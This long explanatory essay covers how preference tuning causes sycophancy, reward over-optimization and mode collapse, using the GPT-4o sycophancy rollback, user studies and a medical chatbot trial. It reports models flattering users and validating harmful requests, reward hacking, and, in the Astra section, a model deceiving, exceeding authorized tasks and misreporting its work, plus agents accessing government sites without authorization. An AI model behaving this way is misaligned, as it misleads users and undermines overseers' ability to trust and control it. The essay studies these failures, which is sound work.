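The main theorem follows almost at once. Let $g$ be any measurable feature of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Its average in the tuned model is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting model's average of $g$ gives the change:

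$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

Since $Z$ is positive, a behavior becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's answers. Ideal tuning can't introduce a behavior that never occurs in those answers, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

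### A worked example

One question in the paper's test set asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that they think it can. Suppose the starting model agrees with this false belief 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time, that $\beta$ is 1, and that agreeing answers all earn one point more than correcting ones. The tuned model then agrees

$$\frac{0.4\,e}{0.4\,e+0.6}\approx 64\%$$

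of the time. If corrections earn the extra point instead, the rate falls to about 20%. The table adds the same cases under more optimization pressure.

| Reward | Agreement rate, β = 1 | Agreement rate, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement earns one point more | 64% | 93% |
| Both earn the same | 40% | 40% |
| Correction earns one point more | 20% | 3% |

Subtracting one point from every agreeing answer in the top row removes the gap and restores 40%.

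The size of the change also depends on how undecided the starting model was. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same one-point gap at $\beta=1$ would raise the rate to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, but at $\beta=5$ the rate would reach 60%.

In practice, answers of the same kind earn different rewards, so comparing average rewards is reliable only when optimization pressure is weak. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. At $\beta=0.5$ the agreement rate rises from 40% to 45%, as the averages suggest. At $\beta=2$ it falls to 11%, because the exponential weight of the few excellent corrections exceeds that of all other answers combined. Strong pressure can also increase agreement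 in the same way if a few flattering answers score exceptionally high.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimization can amplify a reward gap but not create one. In preference tuning, the gap between agreeing with the user and correcting them comes only from comparisons in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. A comparison between two agreeing answers provides no direct evidence about whether agreement is better than correction.

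Under the Bradley–Terry model, if an agreeing answer's reward is one point higher than a correction's, people prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. When the reward gap varies from pair to pair, its average equals the average log-odds of choosing agreement, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, across all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, raters would choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet corrections would have a slightly higher average reward.

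Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters favor agreement, using 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 described each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict the raters' choices. Raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They also tended to prefer more truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

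A slight preference among raters can make a model agree much more often. A preference of 56%, six points above an even split, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. In the ideal formula, that gap raises a 40% agreement rate to 46% at $\beta=1$ and to 88% at $\beta=10$.

Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the preference model rewarded many other things. They got more truthful answers by giving that preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

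Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having an AI grader judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The result was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

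For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the figure was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not prefer flattery in general, and that their preferences depend heavily on who they are, what they are rating and what instructions they receive. Consistent with the theory, they also warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

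Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose a false but agreeable answer because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the misconception. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but the researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

They also think their results support using feedback that doesn't come from people, but AI judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against AI judges whose grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than with instructions that downplayed those values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

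### Testing the prediction

To see how common a harmful reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers from Sharma and colleagues' test collection. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, as in the muscle example. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

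Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, and there the theory predicts that tuning will make the language model more honest.

The researchers checked the direction of change with best-of-N selection, which is rejection sampling without the later fine-tuning. Choosing from a larger number of answers, $N$, applies more optimization pressure. The theory still applies, except that selection weights an answer by its rank among possible answers rather than by $e^{\beta r}$. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a gap in favor of agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

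This result was expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. Still, it shows that a gap measured on artificially produced answers carries over to a different model's ordinary answers. The researchers also compared a Llama 3 SFT checkpoint with a PPO-tuned version of it, and the tuned version was more sycophantic overall. This comparison is closer to real training, but it can't show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

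The two sets of answers also differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some of the gap may therefore come from a preference for a pleasant style.

The theory describes an ideal case in which the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. Real training stops before the optimum, and changing a network's answer to one question also affects its answers to others.

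Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy, a penalty subtracted from the reward of agreeing answers:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\},$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers of that kind. In the worked example $\lambda$ is exactly the one point that restored 40%. They prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising above its starting level, this one changes the ideal tuned model least.

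They did not train a model with this penalty. Earlier researchers had subtracted a similar penalty and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but it is unknown whether the exact version preserves the other benefits of tuning. The penalty also requires a detector that recognizes both explicit and implied agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Because the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, using it also requires knowing which beliefs are false. Even if it works perfectly, a model that endorsed 40% of false beliefs before tuning will still endorse 40% afterward.

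### When the reward model is wrong

Real reward models reproduce raters' preferences, including their biases, but they also make errors of their own. Optimization also favors responses that score well because of these errors. This is reward over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls. Anthropic's 2022 test with two reward models showed signs of it.

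Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization at OpenAI. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

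The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted well, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the first one, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

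Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping sooner would have, but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings, and the Llama 2 team did find the penalty useful.

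Noise in the reward model doesn't by itself explain the decline in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. The real gain is half the gain in score, but it never becomes a loss. For quality to fall, the errors have to be especially large among the answers that optimization favors, such as long, confident ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler example of harmless error. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant on every answer still ranks them all perfectly, so selecting with it does no harm.

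*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as optimization pressure increases. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof assumes that true quality is bounded and concerns selection among finished answers. The result may not hold for training, which changes the model itself.

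How much pressure a given amount of preference data can support was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL divergence $K$ that training may spend:

$$\text{achievable gain}\ \propto\ \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

Because of the logarithm, collecting more preference data raises the limit slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more units of KL divergence, and any more than that risks over-optimization.

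Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This part fitted the peak gold scores closely and far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. The derivation assumes that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, and that developers choose all the pairs in advance, which rules out on-policy data like Meta's. No people rated answers in the experiments, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on them.

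Collecting fresh comparisons seems to help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. It also finds over-optimization in direct preference optimization (DPO), so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

### Why answers concentrate

Even a perfect reward model can leave a tuned model with very few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same ideal solution and compare two answers to one prompt. $Z$ cancels, leaving

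$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}\;e^{\beta\,(r_1-r_2)}.$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers and their rewards differ by 0.1, which may be only a matter of taste. At $\beta=1$, tuning makes the higher-reward answer about 1.1 times as likely as the other. At $\beta=1{,}000$, a setting GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common (they write it as a penalty of 0.001), it becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. The tuned model then effectively never writes the other answer, even though it is nearly as good.

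If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. This usually happens with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns one point. A correct solution that the starting model produced 15 times less often than another correct one will still be 15 times rarer after ideal training.

The paper's title overstates its mathematical result. When the pressure to maximize reward is weak, the ideal solution can keep several good answers, and according to the abstract of the final version, presented at ICLR 2026, common settings only "tend to" concentrate probability on a single high-reward region. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

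The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but one of the paper's experiments suggests that real training can be worse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimum would have preserved the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so any run that settled on 2 must have collapsed for some other reason, presumably because a chance imbalance early in training reinforced itself.

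The proposed remedy adjusts the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that an optimally trained model would produce each of them equally often. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On creative requests to Qwen3-1.7B, the adjusted method averaged 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods, and scored higher with a reward model not used in training. It did no better than the standard methods on a measure of difference in meaning, where all the tuned models scored below the untuned model.

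The theory covers reward optimization, not imitation, so it can't explain the large loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Think during SFT. It fits the later losses under DPO better, because DPO has the same ideal solution as reward optimization.

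## What happened in deployed products

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, and the model became much more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The covariance theorem predicts this increase in sycophancy when agreeing with users starts to earn more reward than correcting them.

### The GPT-4o update

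OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and covered training and testing in far more detail.

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. The reinforcement learning stage uses several rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the company's published behavior rules, and whether users like it.

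The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

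A small calculation shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose corrections of a user's false belief originally earn one point more than agreeing answers, and that each of two changes to the rewards shifts the gap by 0.6 points in favor of agreement. With only one of the changes, corrections still lead by 0.4. With both, agreement leads by 0.2. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time and $\beta=3$, the ideal formula gives these rates:

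| Changes to the rewards | Advantage of agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 3% |
| Either one | −0.4 | 17% |
| Both | +0.2 | 55% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights. The posts also don't describe a test in which the company removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a case in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone posing as a person with an eating disorder.

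### The tests before launch

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. If ratings rose because the model agreed with people more, the results would look like an improvement. New raters, like those OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, would not have solved this, because they too would have judged answers by how much they liked them.

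Some of the OpenAI employees who spend time talking to each new model before launch warned that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules discouraged the behavior and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a vague unease among experienced testers. It went with the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it may seem in hindsight. Interconnects estimated that OpenAI was checking something like hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that it is hard to work out exactly what is wrong with a slightly strange model and that relying on such an impression feels risky.

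The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

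OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The biggest promised change was that hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could each block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, OpenAI's blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had used measurements of problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

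The episode is better evidence for the 2023 claim than most comparisons of commercial products, because both versions were GPT-4o and the differences OpenAI described were largely in training after pretraining. Users who tried the newer version approved of it, but within days OpenAI had judged it worse and potentially unsafe, citing concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. More tuning toward what users liked had made the product less safe. But the older version was also heavily tuned, so the comparison is between models trained on two different mixtures of rewards. It doesn't suggest that GPT-4o would have been safer without preference tuning, and OpenAI said another reward had been keeping the sycophancy down.

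### Do people prefer flattery?

OpenAI published no figures on how much users liked the update. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) give a better idea of how people respond to an assistant that takes their side and how it affects them.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Four were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was reported as 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. On 6,560 statements describing something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

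These rates cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave 885 such answers to the advice questions and 1,432 to the harmful statements, less than a third of its answers in each case. The researchers tried other ways of counting and found the same pattern.

Their best-known figure comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because a model guessing at random would have cleared the poster about half the time. The set included no posts in which the community sided with the poster, which would have shown whether the models were flattering people or were just bad at judging disputes.

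Cheng and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint. The tests included GPT-5, then new, but companies have since replaced all four commercial models, so the figures may not describe the products of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. It sided with the user in all four disputes that the researchers picked for their next experiments, so this kind of sycophancy was not confined to the withdrawn version.

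Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterward, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with the rest.

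| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people were judging their own real conflicts, probably because they knew more about these than about a dispute described in a paragraph from Reddit. Even so, a half-point change in willingness to apologize is large for one short conversation. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Neither did labeling a reply as AI-written, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

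Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. The analysis was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to actual behavior than giving a rating.

People preferred the replies that had this effect on them. They rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first imagined-dispute experiment, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". If models are trained on ratings like these, the training will reward agreement.

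This comparison may overstate people's preference for flattery, because the alternative was harsh. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people may have preferred the sycophantic version mainly because the other one condemned them. Some of the difference in willingness to apologize could also come from guilt in the criticized group rather than complacency in the flattered one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A third condition with an assistant that disagreed tactfully would have been useful, because developers would want to build that kind of assistant.

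The live chat experiment is also limited because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Nobody knows who was right in them, so some participants may have been correct to feel justified. The researchers also instructed the model to be sycophantic, so the results show the effects of sycophancy but provide little evidence about its origin. Cheng and colleagues think that optimizing models for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed them toward appeasement. They didn't test any base models or intermediate checkpoints, so they rely on other work for this claim, such as that of Shapira and colleagues.

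### Medical advice

A sycophantic answer can still be easy to use. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested whether chat models help the public make better medical decisions.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* summarizes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

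| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Most of the knowledge the models showed when tested alone did not reach these users. The models alone scored about 60 points higher than the users at naming a condition but only 12 points higher at choosing an action, partly because the models' own advice on what to do was wrong almost half the time.

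The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often left out important symptoms or described them wrongly, and the models sometimes gave misleading or false information. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that people often didn't know what information the model needed, and that many answers mixed good and bad suggestions that people couldn't tell apart.

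Users who described the same symptoms in slightly different words also got very different advice. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* describes two people with the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. One reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to the hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. A single pair can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between answers, but it does show how inconsistent advice could harm a user, which an average score on reworded prompts does not.

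This trial tests usability in practice, not the effect of tuning itself. All three models were finished products, and nobody used a base model, which might well have been even less helpful. The trial matters for the 2023 claim because the evidence for improved usability comes largely from people comparing answers to a given prompt. A rater who sees a complete question and a clear, confident answer has no reason to mark the answer down because a real patient would have forgotten to mention the stiff neck. Preference data might teach a model to ask about missing symptoms if raters judged whole conversations by whether the person reached the right decision, but few of the win rates developers publish measure anything like that.

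The models in the trial are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may ask better questions. The Oxford team plans to repeat the study over time and in other countries and languages, which would show whether newer models do.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release the model at all.

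The problems were different from those of 2025. Jain said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done. It had also become more persistent at completing tasks. Persistence is normally a selling point in a model that works by itself for hours, but it can also lead the model to ignore limits that stand in its way.

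The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorization. The company was therefore under a lot of pressure to be careful, and we can't tell whether it would have held back the model without that pressure.

Still, the contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI measured deception but did not normally treat it as a reason to stop a launch, whereas in September 2026 it was one of the stated reasons for stopping one. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI listed alignment testing and close monitoring as part of deploying models within the company, before releasing them to the public. These tests may be catching faults that users would otherwise have found.

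It is unclear whether preference tuning contributed to Astra's faults. Rewards for finishing tasks seem a more likely cause of excessive persistence than raters' approval, especially given how closely o3 followed its grader in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. But Jain is not reported to have said which training stage was responsible. The case is therefore stronger evidence about testing than about tuning, though it does count against assuming that each round of post-training makes a product safer.

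### Adoption and improvements between versions

ChatGPT had half a billion weekly users in April 2025, which is a strong argument on the other side. They chose to use it, and it's hard to believe that so many would have returned every week to a base model. In that broad sense, ChatGPT's popularity supports the view of Touvron and colleagues that post-training makes a language model usable.

It is much harder to say how much of this success came from preference tuning, because ChatGPT also had a capable base model, SFT, a simple interface and a lot of publicity. The number of returning users is also a kind of approval rating, and Cheng and colleagues found that their participants were more inclined to return to the model that told them they were right. An increase in use after an update could therefore mean that the assistant has become more helpful or more flattering. OpenAI was treating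 usage patterns as one sign of a good model before it withdrew the April update.

Measured improvements between versions are better evidence because they don't depend on popularity. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 and found GPT-5 safer and more helpful on sensitive requests. The prompts came from real users, but the test answers were not sent to them. Products trained with preference tuning have clearly improved in some respects, but base models, reasoning training and safety rewards improved over the same period.

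OpenAI's quick response in 2025 also shows an advantage of hosting a model. The company spotted the problem within three days of starting the rollout and had restored the old version about two days later. A company can do this only with a model it hosts, because people would have kept their copies if the April version had been an open-weight model.

### No untuned control group

Unlike laboratory tests, deployment involves real users with something at stake. Testers at OpenAI were only uneasy about the April update, but a weekend of ordinary use confirmed that there was a problem. However, nobody outside the company can use such episodes to estimate the effect of preference tuning, because no comparable group of people uses the same product without it. Users of a raw base model would differ from ChatGPT users in skill, purpose and patience, as well as in the model they use.

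We also can't tell from incidents how often tuning goes wrong. People noticed the GPT-4o update because the flattery was blatant. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, had not announced it in advance, and gave too little detail about it in the release notes. A milder shift toward agreement might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product. Outsiders know about the testers' doubts, the thumbs data and the favorable A/B results only because OpenAI chose to write about them after a public embarrassment gave it good reason to.

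A large developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty, since A/B tests already give different versions of a model to different users. The company could give one group a version trained without the thumbs reward, or without the preference stage altogether, and follow both groups for several weeks. Besides approval, it would need to measure outcomes such as whether users' factual questions got correct answers, or whether people still thought a piece of advice was good a month later. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback, so it may already collect some of this data.

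## Repeating a result on a hosted model

A researcher who finds a fault in ChatGPT may not be able to reproduce it three months later with the same prompts. The company may have retuned the model, retired that version, or changed the hidden instructions or the software that runs it. The output may also have differed by chance. Of these causes, only retuning is an effect of tuning, and outsiders often can't tell which one was responsible. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began replacing the model on Monday, so a tester who saw an improvement that week could have attributed it to either change.

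### Updates to the model

The best-known test of whether a hosted model stays the same is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical prompts, while OpenAI offered both versions of each model.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
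|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted without the extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Some of the biggest drops in the paper were changes of format, though many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The June versions put formatting marks around their code, which look fine in a chat window but stop the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, they found that GPT-4's code had improved. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer.

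The prime number result has a different problem. Most of the apparent drop was a change in GPT-4's default guess. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the paper's first version had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

Chen and colleagues' revised paper includes 500 composite numbers and still shows a large drop, but its composites were easier than the critics', which had no factor below 30. The revised test drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version of GPT-4. The March score is therefore only weak evidence that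 GPT-4 could test for primes, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut.

Other changes were clearly real. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it had started replying that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random variation can't explain the difference.

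Retuning can probably change a hosted model's results. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that companies fine-tune their models regularly, whereas pretraining is too expensive to repeat. But outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from preference data. James Zou, who co-wrote *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

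### Hidden instructions and serving software

A model can behave differently depending on how people access it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios, each run with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both the website and the API. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Human graders scored every reply for bad behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good behavior, such as pushing back.

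OpenAI says the API versions exist to show how the website's models behave. Yet GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Hidden instructions or filters on the website might explain these differences, but the researchers could not check.

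GPT-5's behavior through the API also reversed within two months. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in these scenarios, and in October it showed about ten times as much good behavior as bad. GPT-4o hardly changed over the same period, so a difference in the testing is a less likely explanation. The researchers had requested "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that OpenAI can point at a new version at any time. Retuning or a new system prompt could have caused the reversal.

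A hosted model's settings can also change a result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore change a safety result without retraining the model.

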